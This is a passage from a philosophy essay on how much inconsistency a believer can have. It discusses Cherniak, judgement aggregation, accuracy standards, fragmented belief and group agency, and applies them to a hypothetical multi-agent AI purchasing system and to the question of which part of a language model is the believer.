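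Active beliefs must also meet a stricter standard. Suppose we remind Jones of both results, and he agrees that he proved them but says he still can't see whether a = c. We would suspect that he was being insincere or had not understood us. Cherniak thinks the stricter standard applies to any creature, human or not, whose memory is divided into active and inactive beliefs. Contradictions build up unnoticed among inactive beliefs, and the creature can find and remove them only while the beliefs are active. If it reasoned no better about active beliefs than about inactive ones, nothing would stop the whole set from falling below the minimum.

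The right beliefs also have to come to mind at the right time. If recall were random, a person's actions would bear no relation to most of their beliefs, even if they reasoned perfectly about whatever came up. People cannot search their whole memory before each decision, so they need to store related beliefs together and search only part of it. As a result, they seldom connect beliefs stored under different subjects. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing there. They thought of the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as theory, and did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

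Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality", but not every way of dividing a memory is acceptable. Too many small compartments reduce the supposed beliefs to unrelated fragments, while a few large, sharply separated ones begin to look like several people in one body. Even a moderate number can be useless if they separate the beliefs that the person most needs to combine.

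### Having beliefs and reasoning well

Cherniak arranges these standards as a ladder, with the most demanding at the top. The dam example shows how they differ.

| Inferences the believer must make | Cherniak's term | Someone who lives below the dam |
|---|---|---|
| All sound inferences | deductive closure condition | also infers that the dam will break or the moon is made of cheese |
| All the apparently useful ones | ideal inference condition | finds the best escape route even if it would take centuries to compute |
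| All the useful ones that are feasible | normative inference condition | never overlooks a useful conclusion that is within reach |
| Some of the useful ones | minimal inference condition | usually sees the danger but may overlook it |
| None | assent theory of belief | says "yes, it is raining" and concludes nothing |

The normative condition describes good reasoning, which Cherniak calls pragmatic rationality. It is much less demanding than deductive closure, since most sound inferences are a waste of time and a person who kept making them might not live long. But it is more demanding than the minimal condition. Cherniak gives the example of someone in the middle of a proof who has shown p and that p implies q, and who needs q for the next step but hasn't noticed that it follows. This is a lapse in reasoning, but nobody would take it to show that the person doesn't believe p.

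A company that relies on the purchasing system can therefore demand much more consistency than the system needs to have beliefs. If the system overlooks a conflict and orders from an unapproved supplier, the company has good grounds for complaint even if the system easily meets Cherniak's minimum.

### What the conditions leave open

Cherniak presents his conditions as necessary for having beliefs. He leaves open whether meeting them, together with negative rationality, would give someone all the logical ability that having beliefs requires. He says he is mainly concerned with the "ceiling" on how much rationality we can require, because other philosophers had generally ignored it. His argument by elimination is convincing about the ceiling, but it does much less to fix the floor, since it allows any standard between no rationality and perfect rationality, including one only slightly above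 none.

Cherniak also never says how many inferences are "some", or how many inappropriate actions are too many. He treats belief as a cluster concept, meaning that a believer may lack almost any one of the relevant abilities but not all of them. He defends the vagueness by comparing it with a warning that an antique chair is fragile. The warning is useful to someone about to sit down, who has no time to measure exactly how much weight the chair will bear. This is a fair defence of ordinary talk about beliefs, though Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, complains that accounts of this kind leave the boundary arbitrary or vague.

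Engineers sometimes need a number. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (2017) describes a logic in which each belief has a level, k, that limits the effort the system may spend on reaching it. Its consistency test is deliberately naive, so that the computation it takes depends only on k. For sentences without words like "all" and "some", the system can reach every conclusion that follows if k is high enough. But somebody has to choose k, and it doesn't limit how many contradictions a believer can have left when the allowed effort runs out.

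### Context and storage in the purchasing system

We could extend Cherniak's distinction between active and inactive beliefs to language-model systems by treating the claims in a model's context as active and the rest of the shared store as inactive. A model's context is the text it receives when it produces a reply, including its instructions and anything the system has fetched for it.

If the three sentences about supplier S are all in the store, but no model has yet had all three in its context, the system, much like Jones, can have all three beliefs without having noticed the conflict. The audit report and the approval rule together imply that S is approved, but on Cherniak's view the system may not believe this yet, because believers need not have drawn every conclusion.

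If the coordinating model has all three sentences in its context when it decides about an order, however, placing the order without comment would be a serious failure, because the inference is short and the order depends on it. The system would still have its beliefs about other suppliers after one such failure, because the minimal conditions apply to a whole set of beliefs and desires. But if it failed in this way with supplier after supplier, its records would no longer be a guide to its orders, and there would be little reason to call them its beliefs.

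The analogy is weakest where it treats being in the context as being in mind. Human short-term memory holds about six items, but a context can hold a long contract and hundreds of supplier records, and any one sentence in it may have no effect on the reply. A better test would be to change the sentence and see whether the reply changes. If the system places the same orders whether the vendor list says "approved" or "not approved", that entry is not active in Cherniak's sense.

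Information can also affect a model's replies without being in its context or the store. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. If the training text often described S as a reliable firm, this could make the system more likely to order, even if nobody had written that description down for the purchasing system. In Cherniak's model of human memory, by contrast, a stored belief must pass through short-term memory before it can influence an action.

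A system with several subagents has several contexts at once. Cherniak allows that a person may have more than one working memory, such as a separate unconscious one for understanding language. But each subagent can draw conclusions and act from its own context. The stricter standard for active beliefs then applies within each context, while a conflict between two contexts may go unnoticed until the coordinating model receives both subagents' reports.

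We also can't assume that the inferences people find easy are easy for a model, so we have to test the purchasing system itself to get its feasibility ranking. That ranking might change when the company replaces one model with another.

The analogy also makes the store's failure seem more excusable than it is. A program can read every entry in a store of 1,000 sentences, whereas people cannot search all their memories. Comparing the sentences two at a time would take 499,500 checks and would still miss the conflict over S, which involves three sentences. Checking every group of three would take about 166 million. Fetching every entry that mentions S, along with the general rules about suppliers, before each order would take far less computation. If the system could easily do this and doesn't, its failure is less excusable than that of Jones, who can't print out everything he has ever proved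 about a, b and c.

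## Formal standards weaker than consistency

Cherniak says that believers must remove some of their inconsistencies, but not how many. Theorists of group judgement have looked for more exact standards, partly because a theorem shows that groups can't always meet every condition they would like to meet. Some of these standards still forbid all inconsistency but drop another requirement. Another permits the hiking committee's three majority verdicts but forbids accepting both p and not-p.

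### The impossibility theorem

In 2002, List and Pettit asked whether any procedure could always turn the judgements of a group's members into group judgements that are complete, consistent and closed. They assumed a group of at least two people and an agenda that includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". They also set three conditions:

- The procedure must work for any combination of views the members might have, as long as each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and closed. This is universal domain.
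- It must treat members alike, so that the result stays the same if two members swap all their judgements. This is anonymity.
- It must treat propositions alike. The group's judgement on a proposition may depend only on which members accept it, and must depend on that in the same way for every proposition. This is systematicity.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure meets all three conditions and always delivers complete, consistent and closed judgements.

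The hiking committee's votes show why. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q". Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equal support must get equal treatment, so the committee has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, closure commits it to "p and q", which contradicts the third claim. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has not accepted the negation. Closure then requires it to accept p, which it has not done. The same reasoning works for larger odd groups. In an even group, half the members might accept "p and q" and half its negation, so the group would have to accept both or neither.

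The same problem affects a two-thirds rule, and even an eccentric rule under which the minority always wins.

A group can avoid inconsistency by dropping one of the three conditions. It could let one member decide everything, which violates anonymity. It could vote only on p and q and deduce the rest, which violates systematicity and requires the members to agree on which propositions are the premises. Or its members might have similar enough views that the problem never arises. List showed that majority voting gives consistent results in a group with an odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The group then always agrees with the person in the middle, who is consistent. Ann, Ben and Cleo can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have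 to stand at one of the line's two ends.

In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden argues that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence. He rejects the assumption behind the problem, that a group's beliefs should be a function of its members' beliefs. His view fits the purchasing system well, because its subagents contribute findings and don't vote. But it doesn't settle what a group should believe when its evidence seems to support each of several claims that can't all be true.

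### Consistency at the price of silence

A group can keep all three conditions if it gives up completeness and so leaves some questions open. Suppose it votes on k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. If it accepts a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of the members accept it, its judgements will always be consistent. List and Pettit take this result from List's doctoral thesis.

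Fewer than 1/k of the members reject any given claim that the group accepts. The group accepts at most k claims, so even if different members reject each one, at least one member accepts them all. That member is consistent, so the group's claims are consistent too.

The hiking committee votes on three propositions, so k = 3 and a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes. Two votes out of three are exactly two thirds, so the committee has to be unanimous. Ann, Ben and Cleo don't all agree on any of the propositions, so the committee avoids contradicting itself by having no view about the pass, the beds or the conjunction. Failing to decide before the booking closes has the same effect as deciding to stay at home.

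Larger committees do a little better. With nine members and three propositions, seven votes are enough. With ten propositions, however, a claim needs more than 8.1 votes, so all nine members must agree. The rule requires unanimity whenever a group has no more members than propositions to vote on. List and Pettit think few groups could get anything done if they had to wait for this much agreement.

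The rule is often stricter than necessary, because the counting argument applies only to claims that conflict. If the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda contains three claims, a threshold of more than two thirds is enough, even if the agenda has a hundred propositions. If the propositions have no logical connections, a bare majority is enough.

The supermajority rule also does not guarantee closure. Suppose seven of the nine members accept p and seven accept q, but only five accept both. The committee then accepts p and accepts q, but has no judgement on "p and q". It could deduce the conjunction and remain consistent, but it would then accept a claim with five supporters while not accepting another with six, so it would no longer treat propositions alike.

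Dietrich and List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, examined what happens if a group keeps closure and drops the other two requirements. They point out that even a group with no judgements can meet this standard. Yet under certain conditions, including that the group decides each proposition separately, they found that only oligarchies satisfy it. In an oligarchy of this kind, the group accepts a claim exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup accepts it. A dictatorship is the case where that subgroup has one member. If Ann and Ben were the oligarchs, the committee would accept that the pass is open, which is all they agree on, and suspend judgement about the rest.

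Oligarchies have closure because each oligarch does. If they all accept p and q, each also accepts "p and q". But if the group must treat its members alike, every member has to be an oligarch, so the group can accept only what all its members accept. Closure is therefore harder to get than consistency for groups that vote claim by claim, since a large enough group can secure consistency with a threshold short of unanimity.

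### Judging a set of beliefs by its accuracy

The remaining option is to keep the majority's verdicts even when they are inconsistent. List and Pettit dismiss this because they find it hard to see how such irrational judgements could guide action. Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, take it more seriously. They propose a different standard for the beliefs of individuals and groups, and argue that it avoids the usual voting paradox.

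The standard rules out sets of judgements that are needlessly inaccurate. One set dominates another on the same questions if it would be at least as accurate however things turned out, and more accurate in some cases. A set meets the standard if no other set dominates it.

The hiking committee has to say yes or no to p, to q and to "p and q", so there are eight possible sets of answers. There are four possible situations at the pass and the hut. The table shows how many mistakes each set of answers would contain in each situation.

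| Answers on p, q, "p and q" | Both p and q true | Only p true | Only q true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no (the majority) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes (Ann) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| yes, no, no (Ben) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no (Cleo) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

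The four consistent sets meet the standard, since each is free of mistakes in one case. The majority's set is certain to contain a mistake, but it also meets the standard because every rival set makes more mistakes in at least one case. The other three inconsistent sets fail. For example, someone who says that the pass is open, that the hut is full and that both p and q are true would never make more mistakes, and might make fewer, by switching to the majority's answers.

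Nobody could draw up such a table for a long agenda. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, uses probabilities as a shortcut. Ann, Ben and Cleo each describe one possible case, and each case gets a weight of 1/3. Then p is true in Ann's case and Ben's, so its probability is 2/3. The probabilities of q and "not both" are also 2/3. Accepting a claim with a probability of 2/3 produces 1/3 of a mistake on average, so the majority's three answers average one mistake in total. Each reversed answer would add 1/3 to that average, so every rival set of answers has a higher one. A rival that was at least as accurate in every case could not have a higher average, so no rival dominates the majority's answers.

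Easwaran's theorem requires every case to have some weight, and here the case in which neither claim is true has none. This doesn't matter, because the majority's answers are the only set with the lowest average, so any other set must do worse in at least one of the three cases that have weight.

The same argument covers any odd number of voters with complete and consistent judgements. If each voter's case gets equal weight, the probability of each claim is the share of voters who accept it. An odd number of voters can't tie, so every majority verdict has a probability above one half, and reversing it would increase the average number of mistakes. Majority verdicts therefore always meet the standard. But the weights only reflect how the members voted and are not a forecast about the pass. The verdicts would meet the standard even if all three members had relied on the same outdated map.

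The argument also depends on the voters being consistent, because an inconsistent voter's answers don't describe any possible case. It therefore gives no guarantee for a committee whose members are committees with inconsistent majority verdicts. Briggs and colleagues found that the weaker standard leads to a new impossibility result.

Easwaran also allows a believer to suspend judgement. A true belief earns R points, a false one loses W, and having no belief on a question scores nothing. The committee's three verdicts then score 2R − W in the first three cases and R − 2W in the last. The inconsistent set passes if W is less than twice R. Otherwise, the committee would do better to suspend judgement on everything. More generally, accepting a claim is worthwhile on average only if its probability is at least W/(R + W). When W is twice R, this is 2/3, which is also the supermajority threshold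 for three propositions.

Explicit contradictions do worse. Exactly one of p and not-p is true, so believing both always scores R − W. If mistakes matter more than true beliefs, that score is negative, and suspending judgement on both would be better in every case. The probabilities of p and not-p must add up to 1, so they can't both be above one half. Easwaran's standard also requires anyone who believes "p and q" to believe p, because p is true whenever "p and q" is true, and possibly when it isn't. But it doesn't require someone who believes p and q separately to believe "p and q".

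A group may care more about some questions than others, so R and W could also vary between propositions while keeping the same ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a theorem of Daniel Rothschild's that covers this case. By the theorem, a set of beliefs has, under every such scoring, no rival that does better in every case exactly when the believer could have reached the set by applying a single threshold to some assignment of probabilities. The entry also raises the question of why anyone should worry about doing badly by a scoring they don't share. That is a fair question for one person, but a group has some reason to want judgements that hold up under several scorings, because its members often disagree about which questions matter most.

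### Prefaces and lotteries

Voting isn't the only source of inconsistency, because a careful individual can also have good reasons for inconsistent beliefs. In the preface paradox, an author has researched every claim in her book and believes them all. She also knows that every earlier book on the subject contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too, which means her beliefs can't all be true.

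Suppose the book contains 300 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the preface's statement that the book contains an error is about 95 per cent likely to be true. To become consistent, the author would have to stop believing either that statement, for which she has excellent evidence, or at least one well-supported claim in the book. Neither change would make her beliefs more accurate on average.

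In the lottery paradox, one of 1,000 tickets will win, and each has the same chance. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one ticket will win, has 1,001 inconsistent beliefs, exactly one of which is false. Suspending judgement about the tickets would avoid one mistake but lose 999 true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses lotteries like this to show that the accuracy standard can never support a ban on all inconsistency. With 1,000 tickets, the inconsistent beliefs meet the standard unless a mistake is at least 999 times as bad as a true belief is good, and for any fixed ratio, they meet it in a large enough lottery.

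Some philosophers reply that nobody should believe that a particular ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. Others say that people don't have beliefs, only degrees of confidence. Easwaran, by contrast, treats beliefs as the real states and probabilities as a mathematical summary of them. This view is easier to apply to groups, because a committee's minutes record what it accepted, not how confident it was.

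These paradoxes also explain why some contradictions are more serious than others. If n claims can't all be true, at most n − 1 of them are true in any possible situation, so their probabilities add up to at most n − 1 and can't all be above (n − 1)/n. That limit is 1/2 for p and not-p, 2/3 for three conflicting claims, and about 99.9 per cent for the 1,001 beliefs about the lottery. Someone can therefore have excellent evidence for every one of a thousand claims that can't all be true, but not for every one of two or three such claims.

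The purchasing system's conflict over supplier S involves only three sentences, one each from an audit report, the company rules and a vendor list. Each source might be right 95 per cent of the time. But once someone puts the three sentences together, it is clear that they can't all be true, so at least one of them is no more than 2/3 likely to be true. A company that wants to be 95 per cent sure a supplier is approved should not order from S based on any argument that uses all three.

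List and Pettit's worry about action has some force here. A person who believed that each ticket would lose, and acted on all those beliefs together, would throw away the winning ticket. The book's author can safely rely on any one of her claims, but not on an argument that needs all 300. The hiking committee can use its judgement about the pass when it decides which boots to recommend. But the trip requires both an open pass and a free bed, and the committee's separate verdicts on the pass and the bed favour going, while its verdict on the conjunction favours staying. The accuracy standard allows the committee to hold all three verdicts but doesn't settle which one it should act on.

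### Counting contradictions

A company might prefer a number it could monitor. Computer scientists who work with conflicting data have devised measures of inconsistency. One of the simplest is the number of minimally inconsistent subsets, which are inconsistent sets of claims that would become consistent if any one claim were removed. The purchasing system's three sentences about S form one such subset.

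A count of minimally inconsistent subsets could help the company see whether its records are getting better or worse, provided it always stores them in the same format. The count can't serve as a threshold for having beliefs, because the same number can mean different things in different systems. Suppose ten subagents each store the audit result in different words, and ten more each store the conflicting vendor-list entry in different words. There are then 100 minimally inconsistent subsets, one for each pairing of an audit sentence with a vendor sentence, although the system still has one conflict about one supplier. The count can also fall when no conflict has been resolved. If the store contained conflicts about fifty suppliers and a subagent joined all the sentences into one with "and", the count would drop from fifty to one.

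Moretti and Akiba, in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation*, raise a similar problem for probabilistic measures of how coherent a set of beliefs is. The measured coherence depends on how one divides the same information into separate beliefs.

Another measure gives each minimally inconsistent subset a score of 1 divided by the number of claims in it, and adds up the scores. An explicit contradiction scores 1/2, the conflict over S scores 1/3, and the lottery scores 1/1,001. This measure is closer to what the accuracy standard implies, because contradictions among fewer claims count for more. But paraphrases still inflate the total. If twenty subagents repeated one another, the conflict over S would score 33 1/3. Dividing the total by the size of the store wouldn't help much, since the company could improve its score by storing thousands of irrelevant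 truths about the weather.

Even a measure that solved these problems would ignore how much each contradiction affects behaviour. One purchasing system might have fifty conflicts about firms that closed years ago, while another has a single conflict between two rules that apply to every order. The first handles orders as its other records would lead us to expect, but the second places some orders and holds others with no discernible pattern. A limit of ten contradictions would deny beliefs to the first system and allow them to the second, which is backwards if beliefs are supposed to help us predict behaviour. We could give more weight to contradictions that disrupt behaviour, but then we would need to know how the system behaves before calculating the score, and would already have the evidence the score was meant to provide.

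### Good judgements and having judgements

The accuracy standard also can't settle how much inconsistency is compatible with having beliefs, because it assesses beliefs that someone already has. Saying that the hiker who answered "yes, no, yes" could have done better assumes that those were the hiker's answers. Easwaran assumes from the start that a person can believe both a proposition and its negation, and asks only whether a rational person would. List and Pettit's theorem likewise concerns what a procedure for forming group judgements can't achieve, not when a group is too confused to have any judgements.

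Passing the test also doesn't show that anyone has beliefs. If coin tosses happened to fill in the committee's form with "yes, no, no", the answers would be consistent and no rival set of answers would dominate them. They still wouldn't be the committee's judgements unless the committee used them, for instance by telling members that the pass is open and looking for another place to sleep.

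## Contradictions kept in separate compartments

People can hold contradictory beliefs for years if the beliefs never guide the same action. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Even if the street and the railway each turned 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs couldn't all be true.

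Lewis thought that his beliefs had formed overlapping compartments, which he called "fragments". One contained his belief about the direction of the street, another contained his belief about the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he relied on them in different situations. Once he put them together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

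On this account, someone believes a claim if at least one of their compartments contains or implies it. Lewis believed each of the three claims about Princeton without believing that all three were true, because no single compartment implied all three. The account also prevents explosion. The argument that led from supplier S to a warehouse fire used "S is approved" at one step and "S is not approved" at another. A believer who keeps those sentences in different compartments and reasons from one compartment at a time cannot complete the argument. Some logicians block such arguments by rejecting a rule of inference. Lewis was inclined to keep every classical rule within a compartment and ban only combining premises from different compartments.

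Davidson divided the mind for a similar reason, to allow for people who believe p and also believe not-p but have never put the two together. Cherniak's Smith, who holds a match to a petrol tank, likewise keeps what he knows in separate compartments.

### Two maps of Princeton

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that a simpler description of Lewis, a single inconsistent list of all three beliefs, would miss the pattern in what such a person does. He borrows Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a map by which we steer, and Seth Yalcin's suggestion that a believer has an atlas of such maps.

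Egan imagines how Lewis might have behaved. On Nassau Street, when someone asks him which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points along the track. To get from the street to the railway or back, he always sets off at right angles, as if the two were parallel. He doesn't point at random or look for an unusual geometry to reconcile his beliefs. It is hard to say how someone who used all three beliefs at once would act, since no town could have that layout. In each place he acts like someone with a consistent map, but he uses a different map on the train than on the street.

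Knowing which maps are in the atlas is not enough to predict what he will do, because another person could have the same two maps but use the street map on the train and the train map on the street. A description of a believer therefore has to include which map guides which action. This may depend on more than the believer's location. In a case that Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, a student plays expert chess in a common room while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people at the next board. One body of belief guides his moves and another guides his advice.

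Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, record these differences in an access table, which pairs each kind of choice with the information available for it. Their example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows her, he says at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Both answers need the same information, so a single list of what Jack knows would be wrong about one of them whether or not it included that information. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo give each choice situation its own set of probabilities and apply the usual rule of choosing the action with the best expected result.

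An access table for the purchasing system might look like this, if the coordinating model fetched different entries for urgent and routine orders:

| Situation | What the coordinating model receives | Prediction for supplier S |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | audit reports and approval rules | places the order |
| Routine order | vendor list | holds the order |

The single list of three sentences supports neither prediction. A second system might have the same store but use the vendor list for urgent orders and the audit reports for routine ones. Its list of sentences would be exactly the same, but it would do the opposite with S every time.

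### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek accepts that believers can be inconsistent but rejects compartments. He argues that when we learn that someone believes p, we should be able to infer that they don't also believe not-p. Compartments undermine this inference, because not-p might be in another one. They also make it risky to predict what a person will do in five minutes, because a different compartment may be active by then. A theorist could add a rule that no two compartments may contradict each other, but Hoek finds this arbitrary and asks how the compartments would stay consistent if they were really separate.

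Hoek proposes that every belief answers a particular question. A question divides the possibilities into groups, and an answer rules out some of those groups. "What date is it?" divides the possibilities into days. It contains the smaller question "What month is it?", because anyone who fully answers the first has also answered the second. His version of minimal rationality requires that a believer's answer to a question match their answers to all the questions it contains. Someone who thinks it is 13 March must think it is March, and someone who can't decide between 13 March and 13 April must be undecided about the month.

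The requirement applies only to questions that the believer has considered. In an example of Stalnaker's, King William III believed that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William didn't believe that, because nobody in his day could have asked the question.

This gives Hoek a sharper boundary than Cherniak's "some, but not all". A blatant inconsistency arises when two beliefs give conflicting answers to a question they share. "Jill and Jack are over twenty-one" and "Jane and Jill are under eighteen" both bear on how old Jill is, so a minimally rational person can't believe both. A minimally rational person can, however, have opaque inconsistencies, which appear only when the believer combines the answers. Someone might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob taller than Cob, and Cob taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs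 share one person but don't disagree about that person's height. Hoek compares this to a drawing of an impossible triangle, in which every corner looks fine on its own.

By this test, the conflict over supplier S could be of either kind, depending on how the system holds the approval rule. The system might hold it only as an answer to the yes-or-no question "Are all suppliers that passed approved?" That question doesn't contain "Did S pass?" or "Is S approved?", so the conflict is opaque and the system can have all three beliefs. Or the rule might be part of the system's answer to "Which suppliers passed, and which are approved?" This larger question contains both questions about S, so the system's answers to them would have to fit its answer to the larger question. They can't, so the conflict would be blatant. If the system regularly works out suppliers' status from their audit results,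 that is some evidence that it holds the rule in the second way.

Hoek's account also seems able to explain the behaviour Egan describes. Lewis could have had one belief about the street, one about the railway and one about whether they were parallel, and still have pointed as Egan says. The two theories predict different answers if someone on the train asks Lewis which way Nassau Street runs. If his beliefs are in compartments, the one he uses there contains the beliefs that the railway runs north–south and that the street is parallel to it. If he draws the consequences within that compartment, as Lewis was inclined to think people do, he will answer "north–south". On Hoek's account he has a single belief about the direction of the street, and he will answer "east–west" wherever he is, at least until he notices the conflict. We can therefore find out whether a believer has compartments by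 asking the same question in different situations.

### The danger of explaining everything

With enough compartments, an observer can explain even random behavior as the result of beliefs. The machine described earlier tosses a coin to choose between the kitchen and the hall. After a thousand moves, an observer could explain every one by giving the machine a thousand compartments, each with a consistent belief about where the tea is. But this wouldn't help predict the next move.

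Norby (2014), in *Against fragmentation*, thinks that ordinary uses of compartments have the same fault. Suppose we say that Lewis points along the track because his compartment about the railway is active. Norby can find no meaning for "active" here except that the beliefs in the compartment are guiding what Lewis does. The explanation then amounts to saying that Lewis acts as if the railway runs north–south whenever he is disposed to act as if it does.

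A defender might instead make the weaker claim that anyone who believes p acts on it in some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of states that aren't beliefs. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole a hat, a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. For a few minutes, the listener acts as if the tooth is gold without believing it.

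He also doubts that compartments correspond to anything in the mind. Whether people remember something depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it, and on what prompts them. A person who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". Different prompts can bring back different memories from the same memory system, so the boundaries between compartments would not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

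Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in an access table must be narrow enough to account for as much of the believer's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to describe it systematically. A table with a thousand rows for a thousand coin tosses is not systematic enough. They compare access tables to probabilities in decision theory, which can describe what someone is disposed to do without describing how their brain does it. Egan mentions another possible limit, requiring compartments to match how the believer actually stores information. He considers the choice of limit an urgent open question.

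Elga and Rayo's two demands conflict, and they give no formula for balancing them. But an observer can fix the table first and then test it on new behaviour. This is easier for the purchasing system than for Lewis, because the system's logs record which entries the coordinating model received before it acted. An entry can then count as "active" if the model received it and changing it would change the order, so calling it active does more than restate what the system did. If the two-row table correctly predicts 98 of the next 100 orders for S, it is informative in a way the thousand-row table could never be.

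Norby anticipates this kind of answer and replies that we no longer need the compartments once we know the conditions under which each piece of information gets used. He is right about an engineer who only wants to know why the model received the vendor list. But the log doesn't explain why receiving the list leads the system to hold an order. To explain that, we have to assume that the system takes the list to be true and aims to buy only from approved suppliers, and these are the kind of attitudes that the compartments are supposed to contain.

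His point about the gold tooth still applies. A subagent might estimate delivery costs on the assumption that S is approved, even though the system would never place an order on that assumption. A row in the table shows what information the system uses for a task, and we need to know what else it would do with that information before we call it a belief.

Separation can also be useful. Egan points out that someone stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do better to keep those beliefs apart, so that they can't affect every inference and action. The purchasing system might reasonably keep suppliers' claims about themselves in a compartment it never uses when placing orders.

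### One agent or several?

If a believer's compartments are separate enough, there may be more than one believer. Egan raises this possibility with a science-fiction case in which one agent seems to control a body by day and another by night. He doesn't think it is easy to say where the boundary between one believer and several lies. The same question comes up every day for collectives. If a company's sales department records that a product is safe and its legal department records that it isn't, the company may have contradicted itself, or two departments may disagree.

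In *A Life Hack with a Future*, a draft book about the self, Millgram (2026) distinguishes inconsistency from disagreement. A person who believes both p and not-p is inconsistent and has to change their mind, but if one person believes p and another believes not-p, they disagree, and so far nobody has to change anything. Millgram concludes that one of the main functions of a self is to mark the range over which we demand consistency.

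Millgram thinks the demand for consistency is worth making because it leads people to find things out. Someone who notices a contradiction can't sensibly resolve it by tossing a coin, so they check their sources, run an experiment or revise their concepts. His example is Eataly, which found a way to be both a chain and a restaurant devoted to local food. It might seem that such a restaurant can't be a chain, and also that any successful restaurant can become one. We could in theory demand consistency across everything that anybody believes, but the computation would be impossible, so we need to apply the demand to smaller sets of beliefs. Most such demands also allow exceptions, as the company's approval rule may.

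In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Carol Rovane (2014) argues that an agent exists where there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means reaching judgements about what would be best in light of everything the agent thinks. This involves resolving contradictions, working out what the options are, and drawing out what the agent's thoughts imply together. Agents often fail at this, but they still count as agents if they accept it as a standard by which they and others can criticise what they do.

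One of Rovane's examples is the Manhattan Project. General Groves, the officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams of scientists isolated from one another for security. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet to work out what their combined findings meant, and told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend. Rovane thinks these meetings gave the project its own point of view, made up of everything the scientists put forward. A contradiction between two teams' findings would then have been a problem for the project to solve, whereas under Groves's arrangement nobody would have been in a position to see it.

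Rovane applies the same reasoning to her own philosophy department at Columbia. When it revised its doctoral programme, she privately opposed every standard requirement except the dissertation. But in meetings she helped to weigh arguments for language examinations and logic courses that she would have ignored if the decision had been hers alone. She thinks this reasoning belonged to the department's point of view rather than her own. If so, she could help the department conclude that students need a language, while privately thinking they don't, without contradicting herself. Pettit and List, by contrast, hold that people remain whole agents when they join a group. Rovane's position is harder to accept, since most of us would expect the same person to be able to explain both conclusions.

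The two accounts can give different answers about the company with conflicting safety records. If nothing in the company ever brings the records together and nobody there is committed to doing so, Rovane's account implies that two agents disagree. This makes contradiction too easy to avoid, since a company could do so by never trying to be consistent. Millgram's account seems to allow customers and courts to treat the company as a single self, because they have good reason to demand one answer about whether the product is safe. The demand needs a reason like this, because insisting that two rival shops agree would not make them one inconsistent believer.

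### Which part of a language model is the believer?

It isn't obvious what counts as a single believer when one trained language model may be running in thousands of conversations at once. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare candidates for the believer, building on a list by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025). The table applies these candidates to a case where two subagents run on the same model and disagree about S.

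| Candidate | What it is | The conflict over S |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | the architecture and the weights | one believer contradicts itself |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation | two believers disagree |
| Thread | a series of instances that continue one conversation | two believers disagree |
| Instance-persona | the part of an instance in which one persona is active | two believers disagree |
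| Model-persona | the mechanisms behind one persona, wherever they run | one believer contradicts itself, if both subagents have that persona |

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the trained model as the believer because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects the machine that runs the model, because a service may send one message to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. That leaves the virtual instance, which stays the same whatever hardware it runs on, but Chalmers prefers threads. A service may also switch models mid-conversation, and he wants the same believer to last throughout.

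Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new believer. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal states that influence what it produces next. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before it had written the first word of the line. A replacement model receives the text so far but not these states, so it has to build its own and might end the line with "habit" instead.

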